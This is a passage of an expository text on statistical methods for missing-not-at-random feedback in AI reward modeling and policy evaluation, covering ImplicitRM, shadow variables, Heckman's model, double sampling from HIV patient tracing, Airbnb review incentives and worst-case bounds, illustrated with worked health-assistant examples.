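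Explicit replies have the same problem. Under the health assistant's style A, 70% of patients recover, and those who recover are half as likely to reply as those who don't. The developer would receive the same 140 reports of recovery and 120 reports of failure if 53.8% of patients recovered and 26% replied whatever their outcome. When only one outcome can be missing, every pattern of selective replies has a counterpart that produces the same records but in which outcomes are missing at random, so no test of the replies alone can prove that outcomes are missing not at random. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) describes a general way to build this counterpart, based on work by Molenberghs and colleagues.

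### ImplicitRM and its four hidden groups

Wang and colleagues propose a method called ImplicitRM for signals such as copying. It tries to estimate both satisfaction and the inclination to copy, and sorts users into four groups, only one of which leaves a record in the log. The table shows how the users who didn't copy would divide under each explanation of the 30% copy rate.

| Group | Copies the answer? | Share of non-copiers if 60% are satisfied and 50% inclined | Share of non-copiers if 30% are satisfied and 100% inclined |
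|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and inclined to copy | Yes | None | None |
| Satisfied, not inclined | No | 3/7 | None |
| Dissatisfied, inclined | No | 2/7 | All |
| Dissatisfied, not inclined | No | 2/7 | None |

A language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. Two small networks then use these numbers to predict the chance that the user is satisfied and the chance that they are inclined to copy. The method uses both predictions to calculate how likely it is that the user was satisfied with each uncopied answer. It then updates both networks, treating an uncopied answer as, say, 3/7 satisfied and 4/7 dissatisfied, and repeats the calculation and the update. This is much like the EM algorithm for purchases that haven't arrived yet.

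Wang and colleagues prove that the satisfaction network's training loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, meaning that on average it equals the loss the developer would get by asking every user. The proof is sound, but a developer who had the correct probabilities would already know most of what they wanted to find out, since the probabilities include the chance that a silent user was satisfied.

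The copying example shows why the premise matters. If the networks start from 60% satisfied and 50% inclined, the next estimate of satisfaction is 30% + 70% × 3/7 = 60%, so nothing changes. If they start from 30% and 100%, they stay there too. The formulas also treat the two networks identically, so swapping their predictions, to 50% satisfied and 60% inclined, fits the data equally well. With many kinds of answers, a network can't fit a separate number to each kind, which may favor one explanation over another. But that would be due to the network's design, and there is no particular reason why the favored explanation should match what users think.

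Even so, ImplicitRM did better than counting silence as dislike on the same three datasets the team used to test the existing corrections. It raised R² from 0.12 to 0.31 on HelpSteer, from 0.15 to 0.52 on UltraFeedback and from 0.55 to 0.79 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The team also used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse harmful requests. A second language model judged 92.6% of Qwen's responses on the HarmBench safety test to be safe after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 83.8% when silence counted as dislike. On WildGuardMix, the figures were 88.3% and 76.5%.

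The simulated feedback in these tests was easier to learn from than real feedback. The team made a user's inclination to act depend on the true label, then hid or revealed positive feedback at random to reach a chosen rate. Satisfied simulated users therefore seem to have been about equally likely to copy from any answer, whereas real users are much more likely to copy a useful table than a friendly remark. As expected, simpler methods that assume a constant chance of copying did well on this data. The best of the existing methods reached 0.28, 0.48 and 0.75 on the three datasets, not far behind ImplicitRM.

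One of the paper's checks also suggests that part of the gain has another source. The researchers assumed that every satisfied user was inclined to copy, so every uncopied answer counted as a sign of dissatisfaction. By the paper's equations, this gives the same loss as counting silence as dislike, yet it reached an R² of 0.24 on HelpSteer, compared with 0.12 for counting silence as dislike. Differences in training settings may explain the gap.

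### Shadow variables

A developer can often do better by finding a further measurement that exists for silent cases too. Statisticians call it a shadow variable if it is related to the outcome but, once the outcome and the other records are known, has no connection to whether anyone recorded the outcome. Writing Z for the measurement, this second requirement, known as exclusion, is

P(Z | R, x, a, O = 1) = P(Z | R, x, a, O = 0)

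Suppose all the health assistant's patients have a routine blood test two weeks after the follow-up message. The result is normal for 90% of those who had recovered by the time of the message and 30% of those who hadn't. The developer can learn these rates from the patients who replied. Under style B, 216 of the 240 who reported recovery had a normal test, and so did 12 of the 40 who reported no recovery.

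Of the 720 patients who didn't reply under style B, 432 had a normal test, or 60%. If exclusion holds, the rates of 90% and 30% apply to them as well, so the share s who recovered must satisfy

0.9 × s + 0.3 × (1 − s) = 0.6

The solution is s = 0.5, so half of the silent patients recovered. Adding these 360 recoveries to the 240 reported ones gives the true rate of 60%. Under style A, 75.4% of the silent patients had a normal test. The same calculation gives 560 recoveries among them and an overall recovery rate of 70%, so the developer now ranks the styles correctly.

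Simply adding the blood test to an ordinary imputation model doesn't achieve this:

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| True recovery rate | 70% | 60% |
| Silent patients dropped | 53.8% | 85.7% |
| Imputation using the blood test | 60% | 78% |
| Blood test as a shadow variable | 70% | 60% |

Imputation uses the recovery rate among patients with a normal test. That rate is 95% among style B's repliers, which is too high for silent patients because recovered patients were four times as likely to reply. The shadow variable method instead uses the share of recovered patients who have a normal test, which is the same for repliers and silent patients if exclusion holds.

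Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015), in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, explain why this works by counting unknowns. Patients who reply fall into four groups, according to whether they recovered and whether their test was normal. Silent patients fall into two groups, according to their test result alone. The six shares add up to 100%, so five of them are independent. There are also five unknowns. Three describe the shares of patients with each of the four combinations of recovery and test result, and two are the reply rates of recovered and other patients. Without exclusion, the reply rate could also depend on the test, and there would be seven unknowns.

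An outcome with more possible values needs a more detailed shadow variable. Suppose patients can have a good, fair or poor recovery, and the test is normal for 90%, 60% and 30% respectively. If 60% of the silent patients have a normal test, all the silent patients could have had a fair recovery, or half could have had a good one and half a poor one. The requirement called completeness rules out this ambiguity. For the same reason, a yes-or-no shadow variable isn't enough for a continuous outcome, as *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015) points out.

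### Finding a usable shadow variable

Miao and colleagues give an example from a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Some teachers didn't return their assessments, and whether they did may have depended on what they thought of the child, but the researchers had a report from every child's parents. The parents' view is related to the teacher's, and it probably doesn't affect whether the teacher returns a form. *Nonparametric Estimation of Path-specific Effects in Presence of Nonignorable Missing Covariates* (2024) uses alcoholic hepatitis, diagnosed from laboratory results, as a shadow variable for drinking that patients don't report. This is less convincing if patients know their diagnosis, because someone whose doctor has just blamed their liver disease on alcohol may be less willing to answer questions about drinking than an equally heavy drinker without the diagnosis.

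Chat systems can draw a candidate shadow variable from the conversation transcript, which exists even when the user leaves no rating. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) uses a language model to read customer-service transcripts and score features such as whether the problem was solved. The method allows the score to be biased or inaccurate because it uses the score only as a shadow variable, never as a substitute for the rating. The score is often too crude to satisfy completeness, so the method gives a range for average satisfaction rather than a single estimate. In experiments that combined real dialogues with simulated elements, these ranges were about 89% narrower than ranges calculated without the transcripts.

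The method still needs exclusion, which the records can't confirm. A language model might give low scores to conversations with irritable customers, who may also be more likely to leave a rating than other equally satisfied customers. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend asking the model about the service and leaving out the customer's history and personality, even though these would help it predict the rating. They also calculate how much the range widens if exclusion is only approximately true.

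A shadow variable also has to be closely related to the outcome. If the developer knew the rates of 90% and 30% exactly, the estimated recovery rate among the 720 silent patients would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the test were instead normal for 62% of recovered patients and 58% of others, the standard error would be about 46 points, and the test would be almost useless.

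Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, shows how an analysis can go wrong this way. He revisited a study he co-wrote in 2013 of 9,780 credit applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000 of them, and only those applicants have a repayment record. The earlier study used the number of months at the current address as its shadow variable because this had almost no influence on the bank's decisions, but it also had almost no relation to repayment. The study estimated that the odds of acceptance were 939 times as high for applicants who would repay as for those who wouldn't. Bücker's approximate 95% range for this figure runs from 1.6 to about 630,000.

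None of the 13 recorded characteristics would have worked, and neither would any of the six that Bücker examined in 1.8 million applications to the American company Lending Club. There, the credit score influenced acceptance about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment. Bücker proves that if a lender accepts applicants according to a model that predicts default, any characteristic that improves the model's predictions also affects who gets a loan, which violates exclusion. That leaves information the model couldn't use, such as a pattern too complex for it.

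The same argument applies to a hospital whose AI model uses everything in the patient's record to decide who gets a test. A later measurement is a better candidate because the model didn't have it when it decided. But the decision can affect later measurements, just as a refused loan can affect someone's finances.

### Filling in rewards from the next state

Medical records often contain a later measurement of this kind, because staff keep recording a patient's condition after an outcome goes missing. Wei and colleagues use these measurements to evaluate policies that make a series of decisions. Their shadow variable for each missing reward is the patient's next state, which includes the vital signs, laboratory results and other information available at the next decision.

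They don't solve for the share of successes. Instead, they look for a bridge function b, which turns the next state s′ into a value that can replace the missing reward. It must satisfy

E[b(s, a, s′) | R, s, a] = R

This means that, averaged over all the next states that can follow a given outcome, the replacement value equals that outcome. In the blood test example, let u be the value for a normal test and v the value for an abnormal one. The condition gives an equation for recovered patients and another for the rest:

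0.9 × u + 0.1 × v = 1

0.3 × u + 0.7 × v = 0

The solution is u = 1.17 and v = −0.5. Neither value is a possible outcome for an individual patient, but they are right on average. Among style B's silent patients, 60% of whom had a normal test, the average is 0.6 × 1.17 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the correct share of recoveries. A weak shadow variable produces extreme values. With rates of 62% and 58%, a normal test would count as 10.5 and an abnormal one as −14.5, so a few chance results could greatly change the estimate.

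Real states contain many numbers, so Wei and colleagues fit the bridge function to the recorded cases by training it against a second function. The second function picks out situations and outcomes where the bridge function's errors don't average out to zero. They then use the bridge function to fill in missing rewards and estimate the policy's value by working backwards from the last decision. Unlike inverse probability weighting, this doesn't require a model of how likely each outcome is to be recorded.

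### The sepsis test

Wei and colleagues tested the method on hospital records of 13,943 intensive care patients with sepsis. They followed each patient for ten four-hour steps. At each step, 48 features described the patient's state, and doctors chose among 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was the improvement in the SOFA score, which measures organ failure on a scale from 0 to 24. All rewards were on record, so the researchers removed 20% to 80% of them, mostly the worse ones, to simulate missing outcomes. They then compared several estimates of a new policy's total reward.

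| Share of rewards removed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate with all rewards | 2.94 | 2.81 | 2.46 | 2.32 |
| Bridge function | 2.99 | 3.39 | 3.81 | 4.98 |
| Recorded rewards only | 4.54 | 5.81 | 7.33 | 11.76 |
| Ordinary imputation | 6.22 | 9.55 | 13.17 | 20.02 |

(The figures in the top row differ because the policy gives lower doses after a missing reward.)

The bridge function was very accurate when 20% of the rewards were missing and better than the alternatives throughout. But with 80% missing, its estimate was more than twice the true value. The reported standard error was only 0.03 because it measures variation between patients and doesn't include the bias.

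The comparison also favored the bridge function in two ways. Ordinary imputation used only the current state and action, so it lacked the information in the next state. Wei and colleagues also list the SOFA score among the features of a patient's state. If that score was updated at every step, subtracting one score from the next would give the missing reward. An error of 2.66 points despite these advantages suggests that the bridge function is hard to estimate well, even when the theory guarantees that a correct one exists.

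The test doesn't account for probably the greatest danger in practice, that patients with missing outcomes receive different care. Suppose that under style B of the health assistant, a nurse phones everyone who hasn't replied and adjusts their treatment before the blood test. The blood test is then normal for 95% of the silent patients who had already recovered and 50% of the others, instead of the 90% and 30% found among patients who replied. Overall, 72.5% of silent patients have a normal result. The developer, still using the rates from patients who replied, concludes that 71% of the silent patients had recovered by the time of the message, when only 50% had. The estimate for style B rises to 75%. If nobody phones the patients on style A, its estimate stays at 70%, and the worse style again appears better.

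The sepsis test couldn't reveal this problem because the researchers removed the rewards long after treatment had ended, when missing rewards could no longer affect anyone's care. Wei and colleagues allow a policy to respond to a missing reward, but only at the next decision, after staff have measured the next state. In a real hospital, a missing score might mean the patient had moved to another ward or staff were dealing with an emergency, either of which could directly affect the next measurement.

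Occasionally the developer can tell that something is wrong because the arithmetic gives an impossible result. If 95% of silent patients had a normal test, the original rates would imply that 108% of silent patients had recovered. But the phone calls in the example lead to a believable 71%, so the developer would have to learn about the calls from the clinic.

### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman proposed a different solution in 1979, which models the outcome and its recording together. In a simple version, each has its own equation:

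R = x·β + u

O = 1 if z·γ + v > 0, and O = 0 otherwise

Here x and z are recorded characteristics, and β and γ are the analyst's estimated weights for them. The terms u and v stand for everything that isn't recorded. In a health survey, u might include a patient's unrecorded symptoms and v their willingness to answer. The model assumes that u and v follow a joint bell curve (a bivariate normal distribution) with correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, patients who are healthier than expected from their records are also more likely to reply.

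The bell curve implies a precise correction. Among recorded cases, the average outcome is

x·β + ρ × σ × λ(z·γ)

where σ is the standard deviation of u. The function λ depends only on the reply rate, and it is about 0.80 when half of patients reply and 1.53 when 16% do. It gets larger as replies get rarer because the few who still reply are more unusual.

Suppose the developer asks patients for a health score from 0 to 100 and sends a reminder to a random half of them. With a reminder, 50% reply and report an average score of 64.0. Without one, 16% reply and the average is 67.6. Because the reminders were random, the two halves are equally healthy, so the difference must come from who replied. Writing m for the true average and k for ρ × σ, the model gives

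m + 0.80 × k = 64.0

m + 1.53 × k = 67.6

The solution is an average of about 60, lower than in either set of replies.

In this example, the reminder is an instrumental variable, like the judges in the bail studies. A shadow variable is the opposite, since it is related to the outcome and must not affect recording. The model can be used without an instrument, but the correction then depends entirely on the assumed bell curve. Miao and colleagues warn that assuming a shape doesn't always lead to a single answer. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve and the chance of a reply follows a standard logistic curve, two different sets of parameter values can produce the same records.

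The assumption matters even when there is an instrument. In the example, the replies show that patients who answer only when they get a reminder have an average score of about 62. Half of all patients never answer, and the model's estimate of 56 for them comes only from the bell curve. If their true average were 50, the overall average would be 57, and the replies would be the same.

The model uses only one correlation to describe who replies, so it can't represent a service whose happiest and unhappiest customers are both more likely to leave a rating than those in between. Online reviews often follow this pattern, according to research cited by Chen and colleagues, while in surveys of earnings, people at both extremes are the least likely to answer.

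### Choosing between the assumptions

| Approach | Further data required | What the developer has to defend |
|---|---|---|
| ImplicitRM | None | The model correctly separates satisfaction from the inclination to copy. |
| Shadow variable | A measurement that also exists for silent cases | Among cases with the same outcome and records, the measurement is unrelated to whether the outcome was recorded. |
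| Heckman's model | Preferably something that changes the reply rate and nothing else | Unrecorded influences on the outcome and on replying follow a joint bell curve. |

ImplicitRM is the easiest method to apply because developers already have the data, but its assumption is the hardest to defend. It also requires that, for any given prompt and answer, a user's satisfaction be unrelated to their inclination to copy. A developer can't ask an expert whether a network has correctly separated satisfaction from the inclination to copy, and couldn't detect a mistake from the log. The method is most reasonable for improving a reward model that the developer will check against direct ratings.

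A shadow variable's assumption is about events that people can investigate, though they may overlook some. For example, a nurse can say whether the clinic phones patients who don't reply, and an engineer can say whether a missing rating changes what the product does next. This makes a shadow variable the best choice when a later measurement exists and is closely related to the outcome. That relation should be estimated separately for each version of the policy, since a new version may change the measurement without changing the outcome.

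Heckman's model is more attractive when the developer can vary the reply rate at random, for example by sending reminders to randomly chosen patients, because who gets a reminder is then unrelated to patients' health. The developer should still check that the reminder doesn't prompt patients to take their medicine or change how they answer. The model's bell-curve assumption can't be checked this way, so the estimate is most trustworthy when the reminder raises the reply rate close to 100% and few outcomes have to be inferred from the curve.

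A developer with both a blood test and random reminders can estimate the recovery rate separately with each. If one estimate is 60% and the other 75%, and chance can't explain the difference, at least one of the methods' assumptions is false. If the estimates agree, the agreement is some reassurance, because phone calls that distort the blood-test estimate wouldn't usually distort the reminder estimate by the same amount.

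## Finding out what happened to a random sample of the missing

A developer can track down some of the silent patients, as well as inferring what happened to them from blood tests and statistical models. In double sampling, the developer chooses silent patients at random, tries much harder than before to reach them, and uses the results to estimate what happened to all the silent patients. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to Jerzy Neyman in 1938. In 1946, Hansen and Hurwitz applied it to mail surveys by sending interviewers to a random sample of the people who hadn't answered.

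Following up a random sample of the patients who didn't reply works even when recovery affects who replies, because the sample is chosen without regard to why anyone didn't reply. The developer also knows each patient's exact chance of selection, so it doesn't need to model who replies. Follow-up can't recover an outcome that never existed, such as the result of a test nobody ordered. In that case, the developer has to randomize the decision about whether to order the test.

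### Tracing patients in the advice example

Let w be the share of patients who replied, r the recovery rate among them, and s the recovery rate among the silent patients whom the developer traces. The overall recovery rate is then

w × r + (1 − w) × s

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who replied | 260 | 280 |
| Recovery rate among them | 53.8% | 85.7% |
| Silent patients | 740 | 720 |
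| Recovery rate among them | 75.7% | 50% |
| Overall recovery rate | 70% | 60% |

If the developer traces only m of the silent patients, the standard error from tracing is (1 − w) × √(s(1 − s)/m). With 100 traced patients per style, this error is 3.2 percentage points for A and 3.6 for B. The estimated difference between the styles averages 10 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9.4.

That is barely enough, because in nearly half of such studies the estimated difference would be smaller than its margin of error. Tracing 400 patients per style would reduce the margin to about 5 points, and the estimated difference would almost always exceed it. A developer who only has to choose a style needs far fewer. With 25 traced patients per style, A would have the better results about 85% of the time, whereas B almost always has the better results among the 540 ordinary replies.

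Some patients can't be found. If the developer finds 80 of each 100, and those 80 are typical of the silent patients, the margin rises only to about 10.5 points. If they aren't typical, the estimates will be wrong. Suppose all 20 unfound patients under A had recovered and none of the 20 under B had. The estimates would then be about 66% for A and 69% for B, which is the wrong order. Only a pattern nearly this extreme would reverse the ranking. If the unfound patients had all recovered under both styles, or under neither, A would still lead by about 15 points. Coppock and colleagues handle unfound cases with worst-case ranges.

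### Why the easiest patients to reach won't do

Sending every silent patient a second message and treating those who answer as representative of the rest would be cheaper, but it can leave the developer preferring the worse style. Suppose silent patients answer the second message at the same rates as the first. Under A, 112 recovered patients and 72 others would answer, so 61% of the new replies would report recovery. Under B, 144 recovered patients and 36 others would answer, or 80%. The overall estimates would be 59% for A and 82% for B, so the developer would still prefer B, the worse style, even with 364 more replies.

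This is why *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) describes the method as easiest to justify when the second round collects data differently from the first. For example, researchers could start with patients' electronic records, then phone a sample of the patients whose records have gaps or review their charts in depth. The sample must also give every kind of patient with missing data some chance of selection. If the developer phones only patients who gave a number, the results won't cover those who didn't.

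A study in Botswana suggests that the patients who are hardest to find can start out much sicker than those who stay in care. In *Overestimates of Survival after HAART* (HAART is combination drug treatment for HIV), staff tried to trace all 68 patients, out of 410, who had dropped out of contact. Forty had died, and counting them raised the recorded share of deaths from 7.1% to 16.8%. Staff never found 22 others. Their median CD4 count, a measure of immune strength, was 37 when they started treatment, compared with 98 among patients still in care, so some of them had probably died too.

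### Tracing patients lost from HIV treatment

The best evidence for double sampling comes from HIV clinics in Africa, where many patients stop coming and the clinic doesn't hear whether they have died. In Mbarara, Uganda, 829 of 3,628 patients who started treatment were lost, meaning the clinic hadn't seen them for six months. Geng, Bangsberg and colleagues (2010) report in *Understanding Reasons for and Outcomes of Patients Lost to Follow-Up* that a health educator searched for 128 of them by motorcycle and on foot, and found out whether 111 of those were alive or dead. Few patients had phones, but Geng told UCSF (2008) that the search was possible partly because villagers knew one another.

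Of the 111 patients, 32 had died. The educator interviewed 48 of the survivors in person, and 40 of them had recently seen a health worker at another clinic. Counting all the lost patients as dead, or all of them as alive, would therefore have been a serious mistake.

The Mbarara sample wasn't strictly random, because the educator worked through as many names as time allowed and could give up on a patient after one afternoon. Two later studies drew random samples across many clinics. *Estimation of mortality among HIV-infected people on antiretroviral treatment in east Africa* (Geng, Odeny and colleagues, 2015) covered 14 clinics in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment among active patients* (Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues, 2018) covered 64 facilities in Zambia. The Zambian team put each facility's list in random order and released it 25 names at a time, which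 made it harder for tracers to pick the easy cases. In both studies, patients counted as lost when they were more than 90 days late for an appointment.

| | East Africa | Zambia |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 34,277 | 165,464 |
| Lost | 5,780 | 28,111 |
| Selected for tracing | 991 | 2,892 |
| Outcome found | 860 (87%) | 2,163 (75%) |
| Mortality before correction | 3.9% at three years | 1.9% at two years |
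| Mortality after correction | 12.5% at three years | 7.0% at two years |

Mortality was more than three times the original estimate in both studies, although only 17% of patients were lost. The corrected figures are still uncertain because tracers couldn't find everyone. In Zambia, the share they found ranged from 54% to 93% across facilities. But the deaths that tracers confirmed are enough to show that the original figures were far too low.

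The East African study also found a reversal like the one in the advice example. After adjustment for differences between patients, the deaths that clinics already knew about put Kampala's death rate at half of Mbarara's. Including the traced patients put it at 1.5 times Mbarara's. A funder who rewarded clinics for low recorded mortality would have favored the wrong clinic. Missing deaths can also distort what a model learns about individual patients. Geng, Glidden and colleagues (2010) warn in *Tracking a sample of patients lost to follow-up has a major impact* that ignoring lost patients can produce false risk factors and hide real ones.

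A program can avoid the cost of tracing by using tracing results from elsewhere. *Correcting Mortality for Loss to Follow-Up* adjusted the mortality estimates of 11 African programs according to how many patients each had lost. Estimated one-year mortality ranged from 1.3% to 11.0% before the correction and from 4.4% to 18.8% after it. Holmes and colleagues caution that this kind of method isn't always accurate for a single site. It would probably be even less reliable for an AI system, since a new version of the policy can change which users stop responding.

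### Looking people up in other records

A death register or hospital database can supply outcomes without anyone making a call. In *Correcting for Mortality Among Patients Lost to Follow Up on Antiretroviral Therapy*, Van Cutsem, Ford and colleagues (2011) looked up lost patients who had a national identity number in South Africa's death register, then weighted these patients to represent all those lost. This is cheap, but patients with an identity number aren't a random sample, so the weights are valid only if lost patients without one died at similar rates.

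Records can also be incomplete. *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy* (Nyakato, Schomaker and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of finding lost young HIV patients. In five countries, tracers used text messages, calls and home visits to find 462 of 680 lost patients, and 13.4% of those found had died. In Cape Town, researchers searched provincial health records for 1,720 lost children and found later records for 1,310, of whom 3.4% were recorded as dead. Part of the gap may be real, since the patients differed in age and country. But the provincial records include only deaths in health facilities, so a child who died at home would not appear as dead.

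The records were better at finding patients who had moved to another clinic. Tracers can miss these moves if a relative doesn't know about them. A sensible combination is to look everyone up in the records first, then trace a random sample that includes people who appear to be fine.

Existing records can also make each traced case more informative. The usual analysis weights the traced patients and ignores their clinic histories. *Targeted maximum likelihood estimation for longitudinal two-stage designs with outcome subsampling* (Landsiedel, Petersen and van der Laan, 2026) uses the histories of all patients to predict survival, and the traced cases to supply the outcomes of patients who were lost. In simulations, this often reduced the variance of the estimate by 30% to 50%, and by as much as 73%. A 50% reduction is about equivalent to doubling the size of the study. But flexible prediction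 models made the results look too certain. With standard formulas, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value as little as 76% of the time. Cross-fitting, in which the analyst fits the models on one part of the data and measures their errors on another, largely fixed this.

### Paying people to answer

Death is an unusually convenient outcome because it doesn't depend on who asks or what they offer, whereas reported satisfaction may. Double sampling requires what Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability, meaning that people answer in the second round as they would have in the first. Switching from a form to an interview, offering a payment, or waiting a long time can violate this. In the survey experiment that Coppock's team analyzed, 72 of 100 randomly chosen non-respondents answered when the payment rose from $1 to $4. This is an excellent result as long as the extra $3 didn't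 change people's answers.

*Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) describes a large Airbnb experiment that shows the benefits and limits of paying for reviews. The company randomly split about 655,000 listings that had no reviews into two equal groups. If a guest hadn't written a review about eight or nine days after checkout, Airbnb sent a reminder. For one group, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for a review.

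The coupon raised the share of guests who left a review from 24.2% to 37.1% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 stars to 4.41. The lower average understates how much the extra reviews differed, because it also includes reviews that guests would have written anyway. If the coupon didn't affect those reviews, the paper's figures imply that the extra ones averaged about 4.28 stars and that only 49% of them gave five stars, compared with 63% of reviews without the coupon. The guests who wrote a review only because of the coupon were therefore less satisfied than those who would have written one without it.

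Only about one in six of the guests who would otherwise have stayed silent left a review because of the $25 coupon. These guests tended to be on shorter, cheaper stays, where $25 matters more. Even with the coupon on offer, guests who had complained to Airbnb were less likely to leave a review than guests who hadn't. Because Airbnb only made silent guests an offer, rather than following up with a sample of them until nearly all had answered, the extra reviews can't represent the guests who still didn't leave one.

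Paying people to respond may also change what their ratings mean. Fradkin and Holtz found that, among reviews with the same star rating, those written for a coupon reflected worse stays. People may rate more generously because they feel they owe something to a company that pays them. A developer can test for this by randomly varying the payment among people who would answer anyway.

Another Airbnb experiment changed ratings without paying anyone. The company hid each side's review until both had written one or the deadline had passed. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports that more people wrote reviews, fewer reviews were favors or acts of revenge, and ratings fell.

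If Dellarocas and Wood's most detailed model of eBay coin auctions is right and the posted ratings were honest, only about 36% of buyers who left no rating were satisfied. Reaching a random 200 of these buyers would test this estimate with a standard error of about 3.4 points, easily small enough to distinguish 36% from the 99% positive rate among buyers who left ratings.

### Tracing the outcomes of an AI system

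A chatbot could ask for a rating after one in 500 replies, chosen at random. Unlike the farewell hearts at Meta, these ratings would also cover replies from the middle of a conversation. But if only a tenth of users answered, the sample would again be selective. The developer has to follow up with the people it selected, for example by calling them or offering payment.

The Kenyan trial called patients daily and lost touch with very few of them. A developer who can't call every patient daily may well be able to call a random sample of 200 that often.

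For a coding assistant, the project's version history is the equivalent of a death register. It shows whether someone later reversed or rewrote a change, and the programmer doesn't have to answer any questions. But it doesn't show bugs that nobody has noticed, and a programmer may rewrite good code because the product changed. Engineers could inspect a random sample of changes, including ones that were never reversed or rewritten, to estimate how often the history is misleading.

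Tracing is too slow to supply every reward. Cursor retrains Composer in about five hours, while the typical lost patient in the East African study had been gone for 1.2 years when tracing took place. Traced outcomes are more practical for checking and correcting a reward model that scores every case. The doubly robust formula does this, using the known chance of tracing as the observation probability. The developer should repeat the check whenever the policy changes.

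### Choosing which outcomes to buy

If each outcome costs money, a developer might pay only for the most useful ones. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice in simulated worlds. The researchers started with records of an agent's movements, hid all the rewards, and then revealed the rewards for a limited number of situations. They trained a policy on these records, setting every reward that was still hidden to zero or to the lowest possible value.

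The best way to choose which situations to reveal rewards for depended on the world. In Graph, where the best possible score was 8, revealing rewards for half of the situations led to an average score of 7.2 when the selection favored frequently visited situations, and 6.0 when every situation had an equal chance. In TwoRooms, the agent has to pass through a bottleneck that it rarely reached in the records. There, giving every situation an equal chance led to a score of 0.7 out of 1, while favoring frequently visited situations led to 0.2.

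For a developer, this suggests sampling rare but important situations more heavily rather than taking a simple random sample of cases. Most cases come from common situations, so a simple random sample would be closer to the frequency method and could easily miss the bottleneck. Searches for the best possible selections also favored situations along good routes, nearby situations from which the agent could recover, and situations with penalties. The simulations were small, and the study measured only how well the trained policy did, so the results don't show how to estimate a real system's outcomes.

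A developer can sample an important group more heavily and still estimate the overall fault rate if it records each case's probability of being selected. Suppose a coding assistant has made 10,000 changes whose outcomes are unknown, 500 of them to payment software, and engineers can inspect 200. Suppose also that 20% of the payment changes and 5% of the others are faulty. A simple random sample would include about 10 payment changes, giving a standard error of about 13 points for their fault rate. Inspecting 100 payment changes and 100 others reduces that error to about 4 points, while the standard error for all changes together rises only from about 1.6 points to 2.1. To calculate the overall rate, the developer counts each inspected payment change 5 times and each of the others 95 times.

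Targeted choice is therefore better when most of the important errors are in groups the developer can recognize in advance. It fails for errors the developer doesn't expect. Suppose a reward model flags 1,000 of the 10,000 changes as probably faulty, and the engineers inspect only those. They may find many faults, but they will learn nothing about the 9,000 changes the model approved. If they also inspect a random sample of 50 approved changes and find 5 faults, the model has probably missed around 900. If they find none, probably less than 6% of the approved changes are faulty. Without this random sample, the developer can't measure the bias of the model that chooses the targets.

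### Consent, privacy and the effects of asking

Following people up can reveal private information about them to others. The Mbarara clinic chose a tracker with experience of confidentiality, and he didn't say he came from the clinic until he had identified the patient and could speak privately. Even so, he asked for patients by name in their villages, and in 63 of the 111 cases he learned the outcome from a relative, neighbor or other informant. A company that phones people about their conversations with a health chatbot would run a similar risk whenever someone else answers.

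Linking records avoids the phone call, but someone has to handle names. In the Cape Town study, a staff member who already had permission to see patients' identities matched the records, then removed the identities before researchers received the data. This arrangement would also suit an AI developer, who needs the outcome, the case it belongs to and that case's chance of being selected, but not the person's name.

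The best time to ask permission is before the outcome is known, ideally when someone starts using the service. If the developer asks afterwards, people may refuse because of their outcome, and the recorded outcomes would again be unrepresentative. People who refuse early can still differ from those who agree, so the developer should report how many refused and not assume the traced patients represent them.

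Asking can also change what happens next. A patient who gets a call about their symptoms may go back to the doctor, and a programmer asked whether a change worked may test it and find a bug. The tracer should ask about the period before the call. Because the sample was chosen at random, the developer can measure the effect of asking by comparing later outcomes between traced patients and silent patients who weren't selected. If the traced patients then do better on a routine blood test, the call probably helped them.

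Researchers should draw the sample after the system has acted, and the selection should not depend on anything the system can detect. If a health assistant could tell which patients had agreed to follow-up calls, training could teach it to be careful only with those patients, and their outcomes would then look better than those of patients nobody calls.

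## Judging a result when outcomes are missing

Suppose a company announces that patients who used its health assistant recovered more often than patients who didn't. Readers usually can't contact the patients or refit the company's models, but they can still work out how much the result depends on patients whose outcomes nobody recorded. They often need only three counts for each group: how many patients it started with, how many outcomes the company recorded, and how many of those patients recovered.

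### Unequal losses between groups

The most convincing claims come from randomized trials, which assign people by chance to groups called arms. Random assignment makes the arms alike at the start, but they can become different if each loses different kinds of people.

Suppose 1,000 patients get an AI assistant and 1,000 get ordinary care. The assistant has no effect on recovery, so 60% of each group recover. Under ordinary care, 80% of both recovered and unrecovered patients report back. The assistant tells patients who are getting worse to go to a hospital, where the trial often loses contact with them. As a result, 80% of its recovered patients report back, but only 50% of the others do. The recorded recovery rate is therefore 60% under ordinary care (480 of 800) and 71% with the assistant (480 of 680). This spurious difference would easily pass a test of statistical significance.

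A reader could spot the problem because the trial recorded 80% of outcomes in one arm and 68% in the other. But a comparison can be wrong even when these percentages are similar. In the advice example, 26% of patients reply under style A and 28% under style B, yet ranking the styles by those replies puts the worse one first.

### Worst-case ranges

The simplest way to see how much the missing cases matter is to count them all as failures, then all as successes. Economists call the two resulting rates Manski bounds, after Charles Manski. Under style A, 140 of 1,000 patients report a recovery and 740 don't reply, so the true recovery rate is between 14% and 88%. Under style B, 240 report a recovery and 720 don't reply, so the rate is between 24% and 96%. A could be as much as 64 points better than B or 82 points worse, so we can't tell from the replies alone which is better.

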